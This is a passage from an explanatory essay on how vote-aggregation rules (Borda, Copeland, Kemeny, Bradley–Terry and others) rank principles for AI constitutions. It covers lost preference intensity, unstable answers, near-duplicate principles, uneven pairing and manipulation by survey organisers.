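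In an ordinary survey, where each principle has its own score, Copeland and Kemeny respect unanimity, as Borda does. The theorem about convex losses doesn't cover the Soft Condorcet loss, which isn't convex, but this loss may still violate unanimity because it approximates a rule that can do so in the linear setting. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods.

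### Whether the rule matters in practice

Suppose that whenever one principle beats another, it also does at least as well as the other against every remaining principle. Then the majorities can't form a cycle, and Borda, Bradley–Terry, Copeland and Kemeny all give the same ranking. In the five-rater table, only the pair of A and C breaks this condition. C beats A, but C wins 60% of its comparisons with B, while A wins 100%.

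One study suggests that agreement can be easy to find. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared five versions of an open language model. One had no preference training. The others learned from the preferences of different sets of raters:

- all 1,394 raters in a public dataset;
- the same raters, weighted to make them more representative of US adults;
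- a panel of 145, selected by lottery to match US demographics;
- an existing US-representative subset of 230.

They tested the models on the 75-clause constitution that Huang and colleagues had drawn from public votes. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, for a total of 15,000 rankings.

Sana and colleagues then combined the rankings using Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley–Terry and two other statistical models: Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, and Mallows, which is built on the same count of contradictions as Kemeny. According to their summary, the model trained on the 145-person panel came first under all six methods, but their detailed results omit Plackett–Luce. Under the other five, the US subset came second, the weighted raters third, the full pool fourth and the untrained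 model last.

This is weak evidence about lists of principles. Five models form only ten pairs, and 15,000 rankings are enough to settle the order even in fairly close pairs, such as the panel model's wins over the US-subset model (57.6% of comparisons) and the full-pool model (61.8%). A list of 136 principles has thousands of pairs, many of them between principles with similar support, so there are far more opportunities for the condition to fail.

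A single AI judge also produced all 15,000 rankings, so they varied because the questions varied and the judge was sometimes inconsistent. People who compare principles may instead disagree because they hold opposing values, and a principle like C can then win narrow majorities while many raters put it last. The study also ranked models by how well they followed the clauses, rather than ranking the clauses themselves. Organisers of a public survey could test whether the choice of rule affects the ranking by applying several rules to the same votes and publishing the positions that change.

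### How Borda's defenders reply

Defenders of Borda can argue that B is relevant to the choice between A and C. The two raters who prefer A to C put B between them, which places A two places ahead. The three who prefer C put it only one place ahead. Adding up the places gives 4 for A and 3 for C, and this difference of one is also the difference between their Borda scores. If the number of places gives some indication of how much a rater cares, Borda uses information that majority rules discard.

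Majority supporters can answer that nobody asked the raters how much they cared, and that the number of places between two principles also depends on which others the organisers included. B creates the extra place, and a different third principle might have created one between C and A instead.

Another argument for Borda concerns votes that appear to cancel out. Suppose six more raters join the five. Two rank the principles A, C, B, two rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, A, C. Each principle is first twice, second twice and last twice, so the new raters seem to favour none of them. Borda adds six wins to every total, and A stays ahead of C by 13 to 12. But the Condorcet winner changes from C to A, which beats C by 6 to 5 and B by 7 to 4. A defender of Borda would say that a balanced group of raters shouldn't change the winner.

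The reply is that the six newcomers aren't balanced between A and C, since four of them prefer A, and a majority rule counts those preferences. Whether their ballots amount to a tie depends on whether one looks at each option's places in the rankings or at pairs of options, so the example mostly restates the disagreement.

Borda's practical advantage is clearer when votes are scarce. With 20,000 votes on 136 statements, a typical pair gets only about two. If 60% of the population prefers one statement to another and the pair gets exactly two votes, the preferred statement wins 36% of the time, loses 16% of the time, and ties 48% of the time. A Copeland ranking would be built from thousands of such results, while a Borda score averages over the hundreds of comparisons in which a statement appears. Kahng and colleagues' proof that Borda withstands errors better than majority-based rules also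 supports using Borda.

The advantage largely disappears on a short list. With the same number of votes on an eleven-article charter, fewer than one survey in 10,000 would reverse a 60–40 preference between two articles.

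## What is lost: margins and intensity

A table of wins shows how many raters prefer each principle in a pair, but not how strongly. A rater who strongly prefers C and one who barely prefers it each add one to the same cell, so intensity is lost before any rule is applied. A rule may also discard margins, but these can still be recovered from the table.

### What each rule does with a margin

A small change to the five ballots shows which rules respond to margins. Two raters rank the principles A ("admit uncertainty"), B ("explain your reasons"), C ("respect the user's choices"), and three rank them C, A, B. If the first two raters swap A and B, A's win over B shrinks from 5–0 to 3–2, and the results for the other pairs stay the same.

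| Rule | A beats B 5–0 | A beats B 3–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland (majority wins) | C 2, A 1, B 0 | C 2, A 1, B 0 |
| Kemeny (best ranking) | C, A, B, contradicting 4 comparisons | C, A, B, contradicting 6 comparisons |
| Borda (total wins) | A 7, C 6, B 2 | C 6, A 5, B 4 |
| Bradley–Terry (fitted scores) | A 0.62, C 0.31, B −0.93 | C 0.27, A 0, B −0.27 |

Copeland counts one victory for A over B in both columns, so its result doesn't change. Kemeny weighs each pair by its votes, but it outputs only an order, and readers can't tell from the order that its support has weakened. Margins affect that order only when majorities form a cycle and the rule must overrule one of them. Organisers who use Kemeny could also publish how many comparisons each order contradicts. With the original ballots, the runner-up (A, C, B) contradicts five comparisons and the winner contradicts four, so a single changed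 answer between A and C would make them swap places.

Borda and Bradley–Terry both rank C first instead of A. Borda averages a principle's margins over its rivals, so very different margins can produce the same score. For example, a principle that wins 60% of its comparisons against each of two rivals scores the same as one that wins 100% against one rival and 20% against the other.

For a pair on its own, An and colleagues show that the best-fitting gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the win share. The gap is 0.04 for a share of 51% and 2.20 for 90%. With three or more principles, the gaps must also be consistent with a single score for each principle, so a fitted gap is a poor guide to how people split on a particular pair. In the original ballots, for example, C ends up 0.31 behind A despite beating it 3–2.

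Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the scores, which discards the margins. This gives the Copeland order, as Halpern and colleagues report, and it also changes the distances between the scores. With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss added for each principle to keep the scores finite, the five raters' original votes give A 0.51, C 0.25 and B −0.79. The majority labels give C 0.91, A 0 and B −0.91. The gap between C and A now equals the gap between A and B, even though C beat A 3–2 and A beat B 5–0. The gaps would still be equal if 5,000 raters had preferred C to A by 2,501 to 2,499.

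Developers may also filter out comparisons with a lot of disagreement or give them less weight, according to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether comparison data reflect real preferences. Filtering removes the pairs whose order is most in doubt.

### What a list of ranks hides

In the 2023 survey on AI risk, the statements ranked first and fifth scored 67 and 63, and the last two scored 33 and 20. The four-point difference at the top spans four places, while the 13-point difference at the bottom spans one. Someone who reads only the ranks would think that the top statement had clearly beaten the fifth and that the last two were about equally unpopular.

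Scores with error bars are better, but an error bar shows only how precisely the survey measured a split. If 50,000 raters divide 51 to 49, the 95% interval for the majority's share runs from about 50.6% to 51.4%. The majority is real, but opinion is almost evenly divided, and a developer would have little reason to let one principle always override the other. Organisers could decide before the survey the margin below which they will report a tie.

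The most useful thing to publish is the pairwise table, with the number of comparisons behind each cell, so that anyone who prefers another aggregation rule can apply it. For 136 statements the table has 9,180 pairs, which are too many for a printed report but fit in a small file. A summary for the public could group principles whose order is unclear from the data and report how often members of each group beat members of the next.

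Publishing an anonymous code for each rater also helps, because others can then see which answers came from the same person and whether they are consistent. Organisers would first have to check that no one can be identified from a long series of answers.

### Identical ballots with different best principles

Suppose we could measure how much each rater values each principle on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are two sets of values that produce the same five ballots. In one, the two raters who put C last strongly oppose it, and in the other, the three who put C first strongly support it.

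| | Two raters | Three raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong opponents of C** | | | |
| A | 1 | 0.95 | **4.85** |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Strong supporters of C** | | | |
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | **4.8** |

When C has strong opponents, its three supporters would be nearly as happy with A, but C is worthless to the other two raters, and A has the highest total. When C has strong supporters, the two raters who prefer A would be almost as happy with C, and C's total is more than twice A's.

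Any rule that takes only the ballots as input must give the same answer in both situations. Borda and Bradley–Terry choose A, which achieves 48% of the best total when C's supporters feel strongly. Copeland and Kemeny choose C, which achieves 62% of the best total when C's opponents feel strongly. A lottery that draws A 42% of the time and C otherwise would achieve about 78% on average in either situation, which is a better guarantee but still less than we could achieve if we knew the values. Adding more raters of the same kinds wouldn't help, because the ballots would still be the same in both situations.

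The example also weakens the claim that Borda picks up intensity from the number of places between two principles. When C has strong supporters, the raters who put A two places above C value A only 0.1 more than C, while those who put C one place above A value C 0.9 more than A.

A majoritarian can object to adding up values on the grounds that every person should have an equal say, however strongly they feel. Adding them up also requires assuming that one rater's 0.9 means the same as another's.

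### When a fitted score follows average value

Comparisons can sometimes reveal which principle has the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit orders items correctly when raters' deviations from each item's average value are independent across items and have the same distribution for every item, provided that two items' deviations can differ only slightly. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. Under these conditions, raters may disagree a great deal, as long as no principle is more divisive than another.

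The five raters don't meet this condition. When C has strong supporters, A's values range from 0.1 to 1, while C's range only from 0.9 to 1. The fit ranks A first even though C's average is far higher.

The fit can get the order of average values wrong even when the majority in every pair agrees with that order. In the strong-supporters example, the averages and the majorities both give the order C, A, B, but the fit returns A, C, B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

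Average value is the mean of what each rater thinks a principle is worth. The Borda score instead averages the share of the list that each rater values less than that principle. If a rater's values follow a normal curve, a principle one standard deviation above that rater's average beats 84% of the list, compared with 50% for a principle at the average. Going from two to three standard deviations adds only about two percentage points. Borda therefore gives little weight to the difference between liking a principle a lot and finding it indispensable.

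Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this loss with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes and gain 10 units of value from the information, while everyone else loses 1 unit. The average gain would be 1.2 units, yet students would vote 80 to 20 against showing the information.

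They add that the underweighting can also be protective, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A survey of principles might attract a small group that feels intensely about making the model repeat its ideology. Under Borda, their intensity gives them no extra weight.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates an average, μ, and a spread, σ, for each item. The chance that A beats B is then Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)/√(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large spread suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. In a test on chatbot answers, raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined.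 The method could flag a contested principle for closer study, but it can't recover missing intensities. The five raters disagree most about the value of C in the strong-opponents example and about A or B in the other, but the ballots are identical in both, so the method must produce the same estimates.

### How much value a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss can get. They divide the average value of the best option by the average value of the option the rule chooses. The rule's distortion is the highest this ratio can be over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best option would have made people twice as well off on average.

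If people always choose the option they value more, there may be no limit to how far the losing option's average value can exceed the winner's. Suppose 51% of raters value X at 0.01 and Y at 0, while the other 49% value Y at 1 and X at 0. X wins the vote, but Y's average value is 96 times as high. The ratio grows as the value the majority places on X shrinks.

Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people sometimes pick the option they value less, and do so more often when the two values are close. Each rater values every option between 0 and 1 and chooses *x* over *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where σ is the logistic curve, *u* is the rater's value for an option and β controls how reliably choices follow values. These errors carry information about intensity, because they make strong preferences affect the overall win share more than weak ones. At β = 5, someone who values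 X at 0.1 and Y at 0 picks X only 62% of the time, while someone who values Y at 1 and X at 0 picks Y 99.3% of the time.

If win shares rose in a straight line with the difference in value, they would reveal the averages exactly. But the logistic curve flattens out for large differences, so some information is lost. When each rater makes one comparison and the list is long, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

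*D* = (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

The maximal lottery, which draws a principle at random with probabilities based on the margins, achieves this limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that Borda's distortion is greater than *D* but no more than *D*². With an unlimited number of raters, the figures are:

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (*D*) | Upper limit for Borda (*D*²) |
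|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as people more reliably choose what they prefer (that is, as β grows). For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the lowest possible.

The proof of the general limit uses a minority that strongly prefers one option. Take β = 5 and suppose a fifth of raters value principle X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.1. X then wins about half its comparisons with each rival, because the minority nearly always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time. The rivals also split evenly with one another. Because every pair in the table splits evenly, no rule can identify X from it, even though X's average value is 0.20 and each rival's is 0.08.

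If each rater makes several comparisons, a rule might identify raters who choose X every time, which is another reason to publish which answers came from the same rater. But such a rule would be unusual, and the same limit still applies to Borda, maximal lotteries and any other rule that rarely chooses an option that loses to every rival.

These bounds are worst cases, and a typical survey may lose much less. They also depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In the model, β is the same for everyone, and people make errors only because two options are close in value. If wording or fatigue causes many of the errors, win shares will be less informative about intensity than the bounds imply.

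### Votes from people with no settled view

Some people answer a question without having any view on it, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people answered the same political questions at different times, and their answers to several questions were only weakly related from one time to the next.

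In a forced comparison, a rater with no view casts a full vote despite having a preference intensity near zero. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 raters have a view, and they prefer A to B by 300 to 100. If the other 600 answer at random, A still wins with about 600 votes, but its share falls from 75% to about 60%. If B sounds nicer and attracts 70% of the raters with no view, B wins by 520 to 480, although three-quarters of the raters with a view preferred A.

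Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets used in AI research. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as errors in doing the task, and one as a genuine view that hadn't settled. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers.

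In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of raters' answers differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

Less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This may be partly because someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

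The paper reports that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content and persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little, so organisers can't solve the problem by choosing different participants.

They argue that the same concern applies to the principles behind Constitutional AI, but they tested only ratings of prompts and answers. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than giving an opinion on something abstract. But principles are abstract, and many raters will never have considered whether being candid about uncertainty matters more than explaining one's reasons, so their answers may be more like those in Converse's surveys.

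An unstable answer can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth counting. Repeating some pairs with the order reversed or the wording changed would help distinguish such people from those who have no view. But these checks won't catch a rater who consistently reads a principle differently from everyone else. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, even if other raters take it to mean "emotionally supportive".

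### Conflict within one rater

A rater may also hesitate because both principles matter a great deal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person with several priorities that can conflict. Its example is a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. If the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, you may also be unable to choose, but because neither matters much.

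Their model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately, giving *s*<sup>+</sup> for one and *s*<sup>−</sup> for the other. The sum, *r* = *s*<sup>+</sup> + *s*<sup>−</sup>, measures how much is at stake, and the difference, κ = *s*<sup>+</sup> − *s*<sup>−</sup>, measures how clearly the evidence favours one option. If *r* is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If *r* is above it but κ is small relative to *r*, the person is in conflict.

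Suppose one rater has evidence of 0.45 for A and 0.40 for C, while another has 0.05 for A and none for C. The difference is 0.05 for both, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them the same chance of choosing A, even though the first rater is torn and the second is nearly indifferent. Flanigan and Si prove that models like Bradley–Terry are a special case of their own model in which raters are never indifferent or conflicted.

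To see whether people experience such conflict, they examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 participants each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eight showed indecision on at least two of the three choices.

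Flanigan and Si also ran simulations in which a program estimated the weights a person gives to five features. When simulated people were undecided but had to choose, and did so at random or by following a bias, the program was much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. It needed considerably fewer questions when they could report indecision. Indecision is informative because it shows either that the two sides are closely balanced or that neither matters much. All Our Ideas has only one button for both cases, but a survey of principles could offer separate buttons for "both matter too much to choose" and "neither matters much to me".

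Flanigan and Si identify another problem, which arises when people judge one case at a time. Suppose a rule must give each of two goods to either Ann or Ben, and a rater mainly wants them to get one each. The rater can't say who should get either good without knowing who gets the other, so the answers don't reflect the wish for equality. If the rater also slightly prefers Ann, who is family, the answers will reflect only that preference, and a program that learns from them will give Ann both goods. If equality has 90% of the weight and family 10%, the best rule scores 0.95 and the learned rule 0.10.

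Better statistics can't recover how much people care about equality from their comparisons, because two people who differ in that concern would make exactly the same choices. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities. This supports surveying people about principles, since a principle like "treat similar users alike" can express a concern about the model's behaviour as a whole, which a choice between two responses to one prompt can't.

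But how much a principle matters to someone may also depend on what else is in the constitution. A rater may want one strong principle on privacy and see little use for a second. *Beyond Preferences* contains some evidence of this. When participants judged the principles of two constitutions separately, they showed little preference for either constitution's principles. When they compared the constitutions as wholes, they preferred one on every measure. Factuality was the most important reason for this, although participants had rated it much like the other principles. The difference might also mean that ratings of single principles weren't sensitive enough, but either way they didn't predict which constitution people wanted.

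### Asking people how much they care

If ballots leave out intensity, a graded comparison can capture it by asking raters how much better one option is. The website Tournesol collects graded comparisons of online videos, and *Tournesol* (2021) explains how the site turns them into scores. Each answer *r* runs from −1 to 1, and the site uses a version of the Bradley–Terry loss in which *r* multiplies the difference between the two videos' scores.

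The paper acknowledges that this method loses some detail. An answer of 0, meaning that two videos are equally good, has the same effect as no answer. An answer of 0.5, meaning a mild preference, pushes the two scores apart without limit when it should produce only a modest gap. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) aims to give a theoretical basis for scoring Tournesol's comparisons.

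Fitting score differences to the stated differences by least squares would avoid both problems. If the five raters answered honestly on a common scale, the average stated differences in the strong-opponents example would be 0.07 for A over B, 0.30 for B over C and 0.37 for A over C. The first two sum to the third, so one score per principle fits all three exactly. With forced choices, scores left about 31% of the squared margins unexplained. In this example, that inconsistency came from discarding intensity, not from cycles in the raters' values.

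Ratings can be used instead of pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a score to ratings by least squares recovers the average value even when people differ in ways the data don't record.

Another option is quadratic voting, which gives each person a fixed budget of credits. Casting *n* votes for or against a principle uses *n*² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit and five use 25. Concentrating votes on a single principle therefore uses up the budget quickly. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) is about versions of this system with a fixed budget and several issues.

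Suppose each of the five raters has 100 credits and casts votes on each principle in proportion to how far it is above or below their own average. If fractional votes are allowed, A beats C by 9.4 to 5.0 when C has strong opponents, and C beats A by 10.3 to 3.9 when C has strong supporters. With this budget, the best principle wins in both examples, which would be impossible under any rule that used the ballots alone.

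People use scales differently, which is a problem for all three methods. A rater who gives principles 0.9, 0.95 and 1 may be nearly indifferent or avoiding low marks. Organisers can stretch everyone's answers to cover the range from 0 to 1, but this gives people who barely care as much influence as people who care a lot. If C had five lukewarm supporters instead of three in the strong-opponents example, A would still lead by 6.75 to 5 on people's real values, but C would win by 5 to 4.5 on the stretched values. A budget has a similar effect, because everyone has the same number of credits to spend.

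The other serious objection to ratings is that raters can exaggerate. When C has strong opponents, its three supporters honestly rate A at 0.95. If they all say 0.3 instead, A's total falls to 2.9 and C wins with 3. The two raters who prefer A can't counter this, because they already give A the maximum and C the minimum. Once people realise this, many will use only the ends of the scale, and the ratings will contain little more information than a plain vote. Raters can also misreport plain choices under Borda, but on any one pair they can only reverse their answer.

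Even honest answers may be unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues mention research in which people chose one option but gave a higher rating to the one they had rejected. The person who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100 wasn't giving a usable measure of intensity. Graded answers also take more thought than plain choices, so raters may complete fewer of them. This is a problem on a long list, where most pairs already have very few votes.

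No published experiment seems to have collected intensities for AI principles and compared the resulting ranking with one from plain choices. The Swiss survey on an eleven-article charter came closest. It asked people both to rate the articles and to order them by importance, and a different article came first in each case. But the two questions were worded differently, so the change may have little to do with intensity.

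Survey organisers could test for intensity inexpensively by asking "how much more?" after a random tenth of the comparisons. In a survey with 20,000 comparisons of 136 statements, that would give about 29 graded answers per statement. This is too few to rank the statements by intensity, but it could reveal a statement whose opponents feel much more strongly than its supporters. The organisers could then ask people about that statement in more detail before a developer adopted it.

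## Near-duplicate principles and uneven comparison

A ranking of principles depends partly on which principles the organisers list and which pairs they or their software show. Either choice can change which principle comes first, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### One rewording, a different leader

Suppose seven raters compare A ("admit uncertainty"), B ("explain your reasons") and C ("respect the user's choices"). Two rank them A, B, C and five rank them C, A, B. Under Borda, C leads A by 10 wins to 9.

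Someone then adds B′, "give the reasons for your answers". Every rater places it just below B, so the ballots become A > B > B′ > C and C > A > B > B′.

| Principle | Wins without B′ | Wins with B′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| B′ | – | 2 |

All seven raters prefer A to B′, but only five prefer C to B′. The rewording therefore adds seven wins to A's total and five to C's, which puts A in the lead even though five of the seven raters still prefer C to A.

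If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as Borda, so its leader changes too. In the fitted scores, C leads A by 0.23 on the short list but trails by 0.20 on the longer one. The votes don't show that B and B′ are the same idea, so the fit counts A's two 7–0 wins as separate evidence that A is strong.

C stays first under Copeland because it beats both rivals by majority on the short list and all three on the longer one. A Condorcet winner keeps first place under Copeland unless a new principle at least ties with it. But when majorities form a cycle, a near-duplicate can change the Copeland result too. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie with one majority win each. Adding B′ just below B on every ballot gives A and B two wins each and leaves C with one.

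Rewordings aren't exact copies either. If C beats A by 501 votes to 499, a slightly clearer version of A might beat C by 501 to 499 and take first place. Halpern and colleagues point out a similar weakness in maximal lotteries, which near-copies can affect, however close they are, even though exact copies don't.

### Overlap in real lists

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, collected 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution, the public's suggestions to Anthropic and a psychological theory of human values. They gave a small language model, Llama-3-8B, 1,800 conversations with two possible replies each, and had it choose a reply according to each principle in turn. They linked principles that led to correlated choices, and the 185 fell into six groups. Finally, they kept the 14 principles that weren't redundant, stayed in the same group when they repeated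 the analysis, and had strong enough links to the others.

The same procedure cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. A model trained on those 15 scored 0.68 on a test of how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards, while one trained on all 58 scored 0.58. The two models had similar scores on tests of misuse, general knowledge and mathematics. The other 43 principles therefore seem to have added little that these tests could detect.

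The wording also overlaps. A principle favouring the "least threatening or aggressive" response appears word for word in both Anthropic's list and the public's. Anthropic's list has one principle for choosing the response that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest" and another for choosing "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" response. It also has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less capitalist cultures.

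One of the six groups includes both a principle that puts individual liberty above collective welfare and one that puts the common good above individual rights, so the groups aren't sets of near-duplicates. They largely follow the lists the principles came from, so they may partly reflect style. All four principles on cultural offence were also among the 15 kept.

Llama-3-8B's choices differed even between the two "helpful, honest, harmless" principles. When it compared one trained model's replies with a baseline model's, it chose the trained model's 58% of the time under one wording and 34% under the other. Its choices are therefore a poor way to find near-duplicates. Organisers could instead ask a few people whether two principles mean the same thing.

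### Giving crowded principles less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study near-duplicates among chatbot answers, but their mathematics also applies to principles. They call a method "robust to approximate clones" if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an item within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the two items scores within δ of each other. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, which penalizes extreme scores, doesn't meet this condition.

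One remedy for near-duplicates treats items as points in a space where similar items are close together. Each item's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other item on the list. For example, three items at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth item close to one of the items weighted 0.375 gives those two a combined weight of 0.42. The other two weights fall slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

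The new loss is

Σ<sub>*x*,*y*</sub> *w<sub>x</sub>w<sub>y</sub>p<sub>xy</sub>* log(1 + e<sup>−(*s<sub>x</sub>* − *s<sub>y</sub>*)</sup>) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *w<sub>x</sub>s<sub>x</sub>*²,

where *w<sub>x</sub>* is the weight of item *x*, *s<sub>x</sub>* is its score, *p<sub>xy</sub>* is the share of raters who prefer *x* to *y*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising it ranks items by a weighted win share, in which a win over an item in a crowded region counts for less.

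With the seven raters, suppose B and B′ share equally the weight that B had alone, so a win over either counts half. A's total is 3.5 + 3.5 + 2 = 9 and C's is 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10, as on the original list. However, the proof assumes that raters value near-duplicates almost equally and so choose between them almost at random. In the example every rater prefers B to B′, so B would still score well above B′.

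Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score at first, but art overtook it when the data included near-duplicates. The averages from the weighted fit stayed roughly the same. The test used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers caution that it doesn't indicate how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice.

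Applying the method to principles would require a measure of distance between them. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Embeddings can place "always tell users the truth" close to "never tell users the truth", because the sentences share most of their words. Someone must also define the space of possible principles, and that choice affects every weight. Halpern and colleagues write that the remedy replaces the work of finding duplicates with the work of specifying which items count as close.

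The proof also assumes enough votes to know the true win share for every pair, and few long lists get that many. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar items and treating each group as one item, so that each group has more comparisons. That would also suit a survey of principles, but someone would again have to decide which principles belong together. The four principles on cultural offence could be one concern repeated or four concerns that each deserve full weight.

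Weighting the principles can't stop every added principle from changing the ranking. Suppose that instead of B′, someone adds a principle unrelated to the others, and raters place it exactly where they placed B′. If it gets the same weight as the rest, A again leads by 16 to 15. This happens because Borda totals depend on the whole list, and adding a near-duplicate is only one easy way to change it.

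### When some principles face easier rivals

The choice of pairs can distort a ranking even if the list contains no duplicates. Suppose X and Y are equally strong, and each beats Z 80% of the time. The survey pairs X with Z 90 times, Y with Z 10 times, and X with Y 10 times.

| | Wins against Z | Wins against each other | Win share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77% |
| Y | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 65% |

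X has a higher win share only because more of its comparisons were against a weak rival. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this. It gives X and Y the same score, 1.39 above Z, and these scores reproduce all three results exactly.

The correction fails if a principle's results against one rival poorly predict its results against another. In that case, no set of scores fits people's preferences, and the ranking can depend on which pairs the survey showed most often, as it did for A and C in the five-rater example.

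The ranking can also be wrong if different people judged different pairs. Suppose the first respondents to a survey are a cross-section of the public, and 60% of them prefer X to Z. Software engineers then join, and someone adds a new principle, N. The engineers prefer N to Z by 80% to 20%, while the public would have split evenly. If these are the only comparisons, the fit puts N 0.98 above X in log-odds, although the public would probably have preferred X to N. Salganik and Levy acknowledge that even their full model, which estimates each respondent's opinions separately, works badly if preferences change systematically during a survey. The model estimates early respondents' opinions of a late idea from later respondents' answers.

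### Late statements and adaptive choice of pairs

All Our Ideas shows pairs with few votes more often so that new statements can catch up in votes. Suppose a survey has 100 statements and four votes on every pair, and someone adds another statement. The new statement would appear in about 2% of comparisons if the site drew pairs at random, but under the site's rule it initially appears in about 9%.

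The site favours all the new statement's pairs equally, so its early comparisons are spread fairly evenly across its rivals, which limits the bias in its simple win share. But earlier respondents have already left, so the people who arrive next have a disproportionate influence on the new statement's score.

Statements added late may also end the survey with few votes. A statement that wins half its comparisons on average has about a 5% chance of winning at least eight of its first ten. The site would then give it a score of 75 or more, while the top statement in the 2023 exercise on AI risk scored 67. Participants added 44 statements in that exercise. If all 44 were like this one, about two would score that high by luck. Without published vote counts, nobody can check whether this happened. Organisers could stop accepting new statements before the survey ends, or rank only statements that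 have a minimum number of votes.

Other systems choose pairs based on the results so far. Matching statements of similar strength is efficient, but win shares are then a poor measure of strength, so the organisers need a fitted model to rank the statements. Dropping apparent losers is riskier. A system that removed every statement that lost its first three comparisons would drop one in eight statements of average strength, with no later comparisons to correct the mistake.

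Harder choices may also discourage people from answering. Salganik and Levy point out that the pairs that provide the most information per answer may not provide the most per respondent, because people may stop if they don't enjoy the questions. One compromise is to choose most pairs adaptively and the rest at random, and compare the rankings from the two sets of votes.

### How people can move a ranking

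Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" to mean any action that moves a collective choice towards what the person acting wants. Organisers have the most opportunities to do this. They can limit participation to people likely to agree with them, ask loaded questions, restrict the options, or choose how to combine the answers.

Manipulation of this kind can be hard to prove because several designs may be defensible. Baum warns that designers can see which defensible option is likely to give the result they want and choose it. For example, an organiser who favours A could accept B′ as a distinct suggestion and use Borda, while one who favours C could merge B and B′ or use Copeland, and both could justify their choices publicly.

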